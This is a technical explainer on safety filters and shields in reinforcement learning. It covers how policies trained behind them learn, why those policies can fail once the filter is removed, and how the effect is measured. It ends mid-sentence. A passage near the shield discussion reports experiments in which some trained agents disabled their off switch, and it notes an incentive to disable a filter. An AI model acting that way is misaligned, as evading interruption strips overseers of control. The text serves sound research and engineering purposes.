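# What reinforcement learning policies learn from a safety filter, and what happens when it is removed

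## What a safety filter does in training and at deployment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A safety filter sits between the agent and the environment, checks each action the agent proposes, and blocks or corrects those it classifies as unsafe. Engineers use filters during training because a robot that explores freely can damage itself or injure someone nearby. They also use them at deployment because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will never choose a harmful action.

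A safety filter prevents accidents, but it also changes what the agent experiences. For example, a robot that never hit a wall in training because a filter always braked in time may have learned to keep away from walls, or it may equally have learned that driving at them has no bad consequences. The robot is safe in either case while the filter is running, but if the filter is switched off, it is safe only if it learned to keep away from walls.

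The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current work, a neural network computes those probabilities. The return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, so safety is part of the objective only if someone includes it in the reward.

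Learning algorithms also differ in which policy's experience they use. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optization (PPO), updates the policy from actions the current policy has just chosen. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from the actions of other policies, usually older versions of the same one, stored in a replay buffer. *FAITH* (2026), a method for systems with many state variables, trains its task policy on-policy and its learned filter off-policy, from a buffer that retains old unsafe and nearly unsafe moments.

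A safety filter is a function φ that takes the current state s and the proposed action a and returns φ(s, a), the action executed in the environment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the filter two aims, in order of priority: keep the system safe, and stay as close to the proposed action as safety permits. An intervention is a step on which φ(s, a) differs from a.

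To the policy, the filter is part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a new MDP, in which proposing action a in state s has the same consequences and reward as taking the filtered action φ(s, a). The policy trains in this filtered environment. As long as φ doesn't change over time, the environment is an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms can be used without modification.

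### How a filter tells safe from unsafe

A safety filter has to intervene while braking can still prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated any constraint, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to keep the system inside a safe set, which is smaller than the set of all states that violate no constraint. From every state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the system in the set. For a car that can brake at a rate of at most 1 (in suitable units), the largest such set contains the states where the approach speed is at most √(2d), where d is the distance to the wall. A least-restrictive filter uses this largest set and intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of it.

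Few real systems allow such a simple formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a classical method, computes the largest safe set numerically by working backwards from the violations, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). Other kinds of filter use a smaller safe set or avoid computing one.

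A shield is computed from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment, usually one with finitely many states. The computation uses model checking, which analyzes the model automatically and exhaustively. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells, where wind can push the drone off course. The algorithm starts with a list of the cells where the drone has hit a building. It then adds every cell from which, whatever the drone does, the wind could carry it into a cell already on the list, repeating this until the list stops growing. The remaining cells are safe, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to end in one. Preemptive shields offer the agent only the permitted actions, while post-posed shields let it choose first and then replace an unsafe choice.

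Assuming the worst possible wind can be too strict, since it may rule out every action. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of a violation within some number of steps stays below a threshold. This doesn't limit the total risk to the threshold, because the check starts afresh at every step and an agent can take a small permitted risk repeatedly.

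For continuous actions, such as velocities or motor torques, the most common filter uses a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant.

The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it, so a system that obeys the condition never crosses. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built conditions of this kind into a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The filter version solves for the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition.

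With a single constraint, the answer needs no solver. Consider a robot at position q whose action is its velocity v. Write n for the gradient of h at q (the direction in which h rises fastest) and c for −αh(q). The condition becomes n·v ≥ c, and Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the executed velocity v′ as:

v′ = v, if n·v ≥ c

v′ = v + (c − n·v) n / ‖n‖², otherwise.

The second line changes v along n by just enough to meet the constraint. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a wall, h is the distance to the wall, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall and 0.5 along it. Then n is the unit vector pointing away from the wall, n·v is −3 and c is −1, so the filter adds 2 metres per second away from the wall. The robot still approaches the wall, but at 1 metre per second, and its speed along the wall stays at 0.5. In a system with more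 complicated dynamics, n and c have extra terms, but the formula has the same form as long as the action enters the equations of motion linearly.

(The condition assumes continuous time, and simulators advance in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds up to an error that vanishes as the step shrinks.)

Two obstacles, or one obstacle and a motor with a top speed, impose two constraints, and correcting an action to satisfy one can violate the other. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, derives a test for whether the quick correction is still the nearest safe action. When the test fails, the filter must search through combinations of constraints or call a solver. This extra computation matters in training because many simulated environments run in parallel. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control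 Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, consider solving a quadratic program at every action step prohibitive there, especially on graphics processors.

Schoellig and colleagues describe a predictive safety filter as one that searches for a sequence of future actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, satisfies the constraints at every step, and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the system safe. The filter therefore needs no formula for a large safe set. If such a sequence can start with the proposed action itself, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise, it executes the first action of the nearest sequence it can find and solves the problem again at the next step. This moves computation from design time to run time, and for nonlinear systems the filter must solve a hard optimisation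 problem many times a second.

Aerospace engineers use the term run time assurance (RTA) for a monitor that overrides an unsafe controller while it operates. The term also covers optimising filters, but the classic design simply switches to a backup controller. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An RTA system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The switch did not depend on whether the unsafe controller was a person or software.

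Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, applied a switch of this kind to an agent learning to balance a pendulum, which must stay within one radian of upright. At each step, the monitor simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller. If the pendulum would leave the permitted range at any point in the simulation, the backup takes over immediately. Unlike a CBF or predictive filter, the switch does not keep the executed action close to the policy's proposal, so the two may be unrelated.

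### Four ways to combine training and deployment

A developer can use a filter in training, at deployment, at both stages or at neither.

| | No filter at deployment | Filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter in training** | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Filter added afterwards |
| **Filter in training** | Filter as a training aid | Permanent filter |

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes sense where mistakes do little harm. A crash in a simulator wastes a little computing time, and it provides data about what leads to crashes.

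Adding a filter after training appeals to people who must certify a system. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the filter is generally simpler than verifying the controller, gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and needn't be repeated when the controller changes. The drawback is that the policy learned without a filter intervening. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which such policies kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides, so that the system oscillated, or "chattered", instead of making progress on its task.

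A permanent filter is the obvious choice for learning on real hardware, where a single crash may destroy the robot. It also lets the policy adapt to the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a touchdown game, deploys each policy with the same filter it had in training, so that the policy can learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* also trains its task policy through the filter, and it puts no safety term in the task reward.

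Developers can also use the filter only as a training aid and remove it before deployment, where it may be hard to run reliably. Yang and colleagues work with humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. Neither limit applies in simulation, so they filter there and aim for a policy that stays safe without help. Mestres and colleagues add that in aerospace, a solver inside a flight control loop needs certification for every possible flight scenario and may fail to return an answer in time. Removing the filter solves these problems if the policy has learned to choose safe actions without it.

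### Which safety, and whose

In this field, "safe" can refer to three different quantities, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another. Safety during training refers to how often the executed actions led to violations while the agent was learning. The other two describe the finished policy: safety of the filtered system is measured with the filter running, and safety of the policy alone with it off.

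A sound filter can keep the system safe during training, and afterwards while the filter stays in place, whatever the policy proposes. Oh and colleagues prove that behind a perfect filter the system stays in the safe set for any sequence of policies that any algorithm might produce, including a policy that chooses at random and one that always proposes full speed towards a wall. A training run without violations is therefore no evidence that the policy would be safe without the filter.

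Safety during training also does not determine how safe the filtered system will be at deployment. The filter in *FAITH* is still learning while the data are collected, and the buffer contains unsafe transitions, so the deployed system may well be safer than it was during training. Conversely, a filter that is proven safe for its model can be less safe at deployment if the model is wrong. For example, a shield computed from a map that omits a building will not keep a drone from flying into that building. If the simulator uses the same map, training will show no violations, and the fault will appear only in the real city.

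A policy can need fewer interventions from its safety filter and still be unsafe without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a predictive filter corrects the path curvature that a learned planner proposes for a drifting car. The filter changes the curvature heavily early in training and makes fewer corrections later. This is encouraging, but the corrections were compared only in states that the car reached with the filter on. With the filter off, one uncorrected mistake can take the car into a state that the policy has never encountered.

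### Measuring filter dependence

The direct test is to switch the filter off. Filter dependence is the loss of safety or task performance when a policy trained with a filter runs without it. To measure it, freeze the finished policy, run it from the same starting states with and without the filter, and subtract:

filter dependence = score in filtered evaluation − score in unfiltered evaluation.

The score may be the return, the success rate or the share of episodes without a violation. Hamilton and colleagues applied this test in a study of 880 trained agents, running each final policy 100 times. They count an agent as dependent if its return and success drop significantly without the filter.

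The difference between a policy's performance with the filter on and with it off shows that the policy needs the filter, but not that training with the filter caused that need. The task may be so hard that a policy trained in the ordinary way would fail too, so a comparison policy that never had a filter is also needed. In a navigation task by Yang and colleagues, a policy trained with the filter and no other safety measure reached its goal in 98.8% of test environments with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, against 51.4% for a policy that never had one. Filter dependence, which is what an operator loses by switching this filter off, is therefore about 60 percentage points. The shortfall against ordinary training, which is how much worse the policy does on its own than if it had never had the filter, is under 13 points.

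That experiment does not include a policy trained without the filter and then run with it. Such a test would show how much of the 98.8% comes from the filter alone and how much from the policy adapting to it.

The comparison also has to be fair, and Hamilton and colleagues found that published comparisons often were not. They tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code and found that some had given the safe method an easier range of starting states, or had tuned its settings while leaving the ordinary method at the defaults. Other studies made the unfiltered agent continue after a crash, so it had to learn to recover from crashes as well as perform the task. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences. In their own experiments, they trained every configuration from ten random seeds, which proved necessary because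 only some agents came to depend on the filter under identical settings.

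## What the policy learns when its actions are corrected

When the filter corrects an unsafe action, the environment responds only to the corrected action, so training gives the policy no direct evidence of what the unsafe one would have caused.

Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and r(s, a) for the reward, both in the original environment. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe the filtered environment by putting the executed action φ(s, a) in place of the proposed one:

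P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from proposing a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the filtered environment it is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onwards, and E averages over the next states that φ(s, a) can lead to. The proposed action appears on the right-hand side only inside φ, so if the filter maps two proposals to the same executed action, both have the same expected return. The task reward therefore doesn't favour either proposal, even if one was already safe and the other very unsafe.

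### An agent half a metre from a wall

Suppose an agent is 0.5 metres from a wall, its action is its speed towards the wall, and the filter caps that speed at 1 per second times the distance. Time advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. Proposals of 0.5, 2 and 10 metres per second then have identical results with the filter on and very different ones with it off:

| Proposed speed | Executed speed, filter on | Distance after one step, filter on | Holding the proposed speed, filter off |
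|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.35 m from the wall after three steps |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m | hits the wall on the third step |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m | hits the wall on the first step |

Over a whole run, an agent that proposes 10 metres per second at every step follows exactly the same path as one that always proposes the permitted speed. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so after ten steps both agents are about 0.17 metres from the wall, and neither ever touches it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, prove the general rule for robots that control their velocity directly. After t steps of length Δt, the barrier function h is still at least (1 − αΔt)^t times its starting value, provided αΔt is at most 1.

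Even the proposal of 0.5 is safe only for the moment, because without a filter, an agent that holds that speed reaches the wall on the tenth step. To stay safe on its own, the policy has to propose lower speeds as the agent nears the wall. It never had to do this in training because the filter slowed the agent down.

Adding a crash penalty to the reward doesn't help, because the filter prevents crashes. The reward that Gadipudi and colleagues use deducts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot and 10 for hitting a wall, but these penalties never apply under their filter, so the policy trains as if the reward contained only the task.

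Exploration can make matters worse by giving an unsafe action a slightly higher reward than a safe one. Suppose the task rewards progress towards the wall, and the policy adds random noise to its speed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. If the policy aims for 0.5, about half its proposals are slower than that, and the filter reduces the faster ones to 0.5, so the average executed speed is 0.42. If it aims for 2, the filter reduces practically every proposal to 0.5, so the agent makes more progress and earns more reward.

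### Action aliasing

Markgraf and colleagues call this loss of information action aliasing. The filter maps many proposals to one executed action, so the learner cannot distinguish them. How many proposals it merges depends on the filter. A filter that picks the nearest safe action merges unsafe proposals that differ only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions. For a robot near a flat wall, these proposals differ only in their speed towards the wall, so the policy can still learn how fast to travel along the wall but not how fast it may approach it. Where two constraints meet in a corner, the filter sends a wedge of proposals to the corner point, and the policy loses information about both directions.

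Switching to a backup controller maps more of the policy's proposed actions to the same executed action. The replacement depends only on the state, so every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same action.

Aliasing affects any algorithm that learns from the proposed actions, in slightly different ways. Many current algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train two networks together, an actor that is the policy and a critic that estimates returns. TD3 is an off-policy actor-critic method whose actor outputs one definite action per state. Each update shifts that action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate of Q. Q is flat across aliased proposals, so an accurate critic gives no direction in which to shift the action. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

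PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic, an older on-policy method) sample actions and make the ones that did better than expected more probable. If some samples are in the safe set, the algorithm can compare them with the corrected ones. When nearly all samples are unsafe and the filter replaces them with the same action, the algorithm can no longer tell which are better. Evolution strategies, which have no critic and score whole policies by their total reward, have the same problem because two policies whose actions are the same after correction get the same score.

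Markgraf and colleagues fixed a single state in a quadrotor balancing task, trained a critic on random actions, and then improved a one-action policy for 50 steps. Without a filter in the environment, the policy reached the best safe action. With a filter, the policy's action stayed outside the safe set, and the corrected action was not the best safe one. In a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal, the policy settled on an unsafe action that the filter corrected to the best safe one, so an evaluation with the filter on would not reveal that the policy's own action was unsafe.

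This is compatible with Oh and colleagues' theorem that training behind a perfect filter can reach the best return available behind it. When the filter maps different proposed actions to the same executed action, many policies achieve that best return, and some of them are unsafe without the filter.

One remedy is to make the filter the last layer of the policy network, so that the critic values only executed actions and the learning signal passes back through the filter. But the executed speed is 0.5 whether the policy proposes 2 or 10, so its derivative with respect to the proposal is zero and the signal is lost at the filter. In the TD3 experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, this design did worse than leaving the filter in the environment on three of four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. They explain that the derivative through the filter is always exactly zero in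 the perpendicular direction, whereas with the filter in the environment, errors in the learned critic leave some slope for the actor to follow.

### Overvalued unsafe proposals

If the critic's slope comes from errors, it can just as easily lead the actor away from the safe set. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that training an actor to maximise an approximate critic makes the value estimates too high. The actor moves towards actions that the critic overestimates, and those actions then affect later estimates.

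In ordinary training, when the agent tries an overrated action, it gets less reward than the critic predicted, and the critic lowers its estimate. A filter prevents this correction for the actions it replaces, which are the ones where the correction matters most. For example, the agent proposes 10 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 0.5, and the agent receives the good reward for moving at 0.5.

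What the critic learns from this depends on which action the algorithm records. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compare the options in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and expect recording the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms. With that choice, the critic learns to value 10 metres per second as highly as 0.5, which is correct while the filter is in place but dangerously wrong without it.

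If the algorithm records the executed action, the critic gets accurate data about safe speeds and none about unsafe ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the critic, because otherwise the value function assigns outcomes to actions that the agent never applied. But the actor's updates may still use the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. Suppose value rises steadily between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. A neural network may extrapolate the trend, rating 2 above 0.5 and 10 higher still. The actor then proposes 10, but the filter executes 0.5 and the buffer records 0.5, so the critic never gets data that could correct its estimate at 10.

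Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm that keeps a table of action values and assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action next. They prove that if Q-learning records executed actions, it converges to the best action values for the *unmodified* environment, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Those values include crash penalties, so a policy based on them would behave as if the filter had never existed, which is what a developer who plans to remove the filter wants. But a safety filter is there to stop the agent from executing unsafe actions, so the guarantee fails for those actions. More random exploration doesn't restore it, because the filter corrects random proposals too.

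Overvaluation mainly affects algorithms such as SAC and TD3, in which the critic estimates the values of actions and the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates. In PPO and A2C, the critic usually estimates only the values of states, so it cannot overvalue an unsafe action and lead the actor to choose it. Hamilton and colleagues found in 2022 that training with a filter helped PPO more than SAC, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

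Some algorithms designed to counter overvaluation don't suit a filtered environment either. Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's values for actions that the policy proposes but the data lack. Gadipudi and colleagues decided against it partly because it evaluates the critic at proposals whose values aliasing leaves undetermined. The algorithm would also be slow. To estimate the value of a next state, it samples an action from the policy, and the filter has to correct that action too for the estimate to match what the agent would actually do. In their multi-robot setting, this would take 8,192 filter computations, or about 3 seconds, for each environment step.

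They use implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead, which learns only from the executed actions in the buffer and never uses the value of any other action. In their hardest training scene, SAC collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was off, and IQL in 8%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of overvaluation alone, because IQL also removes aliasing by training the policy to reproduce executed actions.

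### Missing near-failure states

Gadipudi and colleagues attribute IQL's remaining collisions to a different cause, the policy's lack of experience in states that the filter prevents. A policy can learn the right action in every state it has visited without learning what to do just before a crash.

The agent at the wall is a poor example of this because it controls its speed directly, so its state is only its position, and in training it does get close to the wall, though only slowly. Most robots have momentum, which makes speed part of the state. In the same study, robots with momentum can move at up to 2 metres per second and brake at 6 metres per second squared. Their filter works to keep the approach speed, in metres per second, below about twice the distance to the safety margin, in metres.

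If such a robot is 0.4 metres from the margin and moving towards it at the full 2 metres per second, full braking will stop it in 0.33 metres, but much gentler braking won't stop it in time. The choice of action matters most in states like this. But the training data contain few or no such states, because the filter would have held the robot to about 0.8 metres per second at that distance.

For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if no proposal along a filtered run needs correction, the same run without the filter is identical. Otherwise, the two runs diverge at the first proposal that the filter would have changed. The unfiltered run may then reach unfamiliar states, where the policy's network can only extrapolate, and a poor action there leads to still less familiar states.

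Changing the learning algorithm doesn't fix this by itself, since every algorithm depends on the same data. Replaying old experience doesn't help either if the filter worked from the start of training, because it kept dangerous states out of the buffer. Crowding has the same effect as speed. IQL trained with three robots collided in every episode when tested with sixteen, because the buffer held no crowded near-collisions.

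Even when training data include dangerous states, the policy may not learn from them. In *FAITH*, the buffer of past unsafe moments is used to train the filter, its backup controller and the safety critic, but not the task policy. Switching off the filter therefore discards what the system has learned about danger.

A filter also changes how often the agent tries different safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a nearest-action filter replaces every unsafe proposal with an action on the boundary of the safe set. If half of a policy's proposals are unsafe, the agent spends half its steps on boundary actions. It gets plenty of experience with actions at the limit of safety and comparatively little with actions that leave a margin.

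### When the reward still teaches safe habits

A filtered policy can learn to be safe without any special training. For this to happen, the task must reward a safe proposal more than the corrected version of an unsafe one, and the agent must try safe proposals often enough to learn the difference.

Balancing tasks usually meet the first condition. In the pendulum task that Markgraf and colleagues use, the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright and still, which is also the middle of the safe set. If the pendulum tilts too far, the filter corrects the action just enough to keep the pendulum in the set. A stronger push towards upright is also safe and earns more reward, so the reward favours proposing it, even though the policy has never experienced a fall. Their quadrotor illustration shows why the second condition matters. Safety and reward also agreed in that task, but the policy's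 proposals started out aliased and never reached the safe set.

Navigation tends to be the opposite case. The shortest route past an obstacle runs right beside it, so the best safe action lies on the boundary, where it earns the same reward as all the unsafe proposals that the filter corrects to it. In other tasks, whether safety and reward agree changes from moment to moment. Markgraf and colleagues include a building's energy system that has to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low, where the agreement depends on which of the two matters more at the time.

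A policy's proposals can match the filter's output in one part of a task but not in others. If the earlier example had a charging point 0.4 metres from the wall, and the agent were rewarded for stopping there, it would have to learn to propose a speed of zero at that point, which is safe. But when the agent is 2 metres from the wall, the filter reduces a proposal of 10 metres per second to 2, so the agent may well learn to propose 10 until it arrives. Without the filter, that policy would move the agent 1 metre in the first step, then past the charging point and into the wall in the second.

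The type of correction also affects what the policy learns. Some filters replace an unsafe proposal with a random safe action instead of the nearest one. A random action is usually worse for the task than a well-chosen one, so an unsafe proposal now lowers reward on average, and the tie disappears. Krasowski and colleagues compared the two methods on a quadrotor, averaging over five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Random replacement led to far fewer interventions and higher reward than nearest-action correction. They did not test whether the policies were also safer without the filter, but the lower intervention rate is what one would expect if random corrections teach a policy to avoid triggering them.

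In a contest, even a careful correction can make the policy lose time or position to an opponent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, for example, when the filter finds no safe action near the proposed one, it switches to a fallback policy that does not take the game into account.

A policy can avoid interventions that reduce its reward by proposing safe actions, or by disabling whatever intervenes. Langlois and Everitt tested the second possibility in a small grid world where a supervisor may stop the agent from moving, unless the agent first takes a detour to disable its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone, but those trained with evolution strategies disabled it, as did those trained with a version of Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, that took account of the actions executed at later steps. A robot can't normally switch off its own filter, but it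 may be able to move to places where the filter restricts it less.

Q-learning left the switch alone because it recorded the executed actions and so learned as if nobody would interrupt it. For the same reason, it drank whisky in a companion task, even though this made its later moves unreliable. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the proposed actions instead would fix this, because the agent would then learn about the interference as part of its environment. By the same reasoning, a developer who records proposed actions to teach the policy to avoid interventions also gives it an incentive to disable the filter if it can.

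## Preemptive and post-posed shields compared

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes preemptive shields, which remove unsafe actions from the agent's choices, and post-posed shields, which correct an unsafe choice after the agent makes it. The learning algorithm handles the unsafe action differently under each design, which affects how likely the policy is to choose that action once the shield is off.

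### What each shield receives and returns

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and there may be no outflow, so the shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

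A preemptive shield receives the current observation (here, the water level) and returns the set of permitted actions. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the only permitted action is to leave it closed. The shield also records which action the agent picks, because it must track how long the valve has been in its current setting.

A post-posed shield receives the observation and the agent's chosen action, and returns a single action. If the chosen action is safe, the shield returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns a safe action, which in the basic version is arbitrary but always the same for a given situation.

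The agent can also give a post-posed shield a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one, and picks an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. This gives the agent some influence over which action replaces an unsafe one. It also speeds up learning, because the algorithm can update every blocked action as well as the executed one. For example, a list of three unsafe actions yields four updates from one step.

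The algorithm then needs a reward for the blocked choice, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two. The first is a punishment, which can teach the agent to avoid the choice without ever having the accident. The second is the reward that the executed action earned. With this reward, the best policy may well include unsafe choices, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either reward. Punishment makes unsafe choices less attractive but doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains none.

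Punishment also had a drawback in one of their experiments, in which a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route. All their shielded agents kept the shield throughout, so the experiments don't show how any of them would behave without it.

### What the convergence guarantee requires

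Some learning algorithms are proven to find the best policy in any finite MDP, given enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds when a shield is added if the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP.

The agent must observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. Suppose the tank is half full and the valve is open. The shield permits closing the valve if it opened five seconds ago, but not if it opened one second ago. An agent that observes only the water level can't distinguish these situations, even though trying to close the valve has different results in each. A shield that needs no memory, such as one that only keeps a robot out of certain cells, avoids this problem.

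The replacement rule must also stay the same throughout training. It may be random and may depend on the state and the agent's ranking, as long as its probabilities are fixed. This requirement is easy to violate by accident. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that lets the user choose the replacement rule. A fixed action such as braking and the least risky action both meet the requirement. But the library also allows the safe action with the highest estimated value. If those estimates come from the agent that is still learning, the same proposal can lead to one action early in training and another later.

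A shield that is still learning causes the same difficulty in either design. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train a preemptive shield and a team of agents at the same time, and note that this loosens the guarantee. They also found that after long training, a policy could make its most likely action about 10²⁰⁰ times as probable as the next one. If the shield then learned that this action was unsafe and blocked it, the agent had to pick an action that had had almost no probability, and the resulting update was large enough to cause floating-point errors.

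Even when both requirements hold, the guarantee covers only performance behind the shield.

### Two meanings of "pre-shielding"

Much of the literature shortens the names to pre-shielding and post-shielding, but uses these terms in two senses. Pranger and Könighofer use them for the shield's position, before or after the agent's choice. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) and *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) use them for timing, with a pre-shield active from the start of learning and a post-shield active only after learning ends.

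Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shielding did better than post-shielding, but their agents with a post-shield had learned without any shield. The shields also differed in position, since the pre-shield offers a set of safe actions and the post-shield corrects a finished choice. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the shield's position from the effect of having it during training, so it doesn't establish that removing unsafe actions works better than replacing them.

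### Why masking leaves a blocked action untrained

A policy network for discrete actions usually gives each action a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of action a is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_b) over all actions b. Before this step, a mask replaces the score of each blocked action with a large negative number, so that the action's probability is practically zero.

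*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example of how masking affects training. An agent has four actions with equal scores, samples the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four scores in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The paper proves that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't distort learning about the permitted actions. But because the third action's gradient is zero, its score isn't trained in that state.

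For example, a state might have three actions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the last is unsafe and the shield has masked it throughout training. With the mask on, the agent chooses the first action 73% of the time, the second 27% and the third never. With the mask off, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. An agent that visits this state ten times without the mask has about a 61% chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰) of choosing the unsafe action at least once.

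The 9% depends on the unsafe action's untrained score and on how good the safe actions happen to be, not on how dangerous the unsafe action is. If the first safe action is much better than the second, training might move their scores to 4 and −1. The unsafe action's probability then drops to 1.8%, but it is now almost three times as likely as the second safe action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the general pattern that training lowers the score of a permitted action that does badly, but not the score of a masked one. Even at 1.8%, the agent has an 84% chance of choosing the unsafe action at least once in a hundred visits to the state.

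(An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action would be safe in this state, because the unsafe action isn't at the top. That is no protection in general. Suppose an agent keeps a table of action values that all start at zero, and the task costs one point per step. Every action it has tried ends up with a negative value, and the masked action, still at zero, looks best.)

In a neural network, the score of a blocked action can still change indirectly, because all states share the same weights. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that under masking, a network's representations of states where an action is valid and states where it isn't had a correlation near 0.8. They attribute this to the mask, which separates the two kinds of state so that the network doesn't have to. Rewarding an action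 where it is safe may therefore also raise its score where the shield blocks it. For example, a driving policy rewarded for accelerating on a straight road may also score acceleration highly at the edge of a cliff, if a mask has always blocked it there.

Masking continuous actions creates a different gap. Krasowski and colleagues mask them by shrinking the policy's whole output range to fit the safe range. Suppose a robot's speed can range from −10 to 10 metres per second, and near a wall the shield allows −0.5 to 0.5. An output of 4 then becomes 0.2, and an output of 0.4, which was already safe, becomes 0.02. Switching off this kind of mask therefore changes the safe actions as well as the unsafe ones. The policy has learned to express speed as a fraction of what the shield allows, so without the shield the same outputs produce different speeds.

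### What a post-posed shield teaches

Post-posed shields differ in how they choose the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues call it projection when the shield picks the nearest safe action, and replacement when it uses a backup controller or a random safe action. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds and torques but often not for discrete choices such as "open" and "close".

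With either method, the developer has to decide which action the learning algorithm records. Krasowski and colleagues list four options:

- the proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty for the correction
- the executed action, with its own reward
- both, meaning that each correction produces one record of the proposed action with the penalty and one of the executed action without it

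The three-action example shows what each option does to the blocked action. Suppose that the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, that the episode ends after one step, and that a post-posed shield replaces the unsafe third action with the first. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, if it records proposals, the average change in an action's score is proportional to

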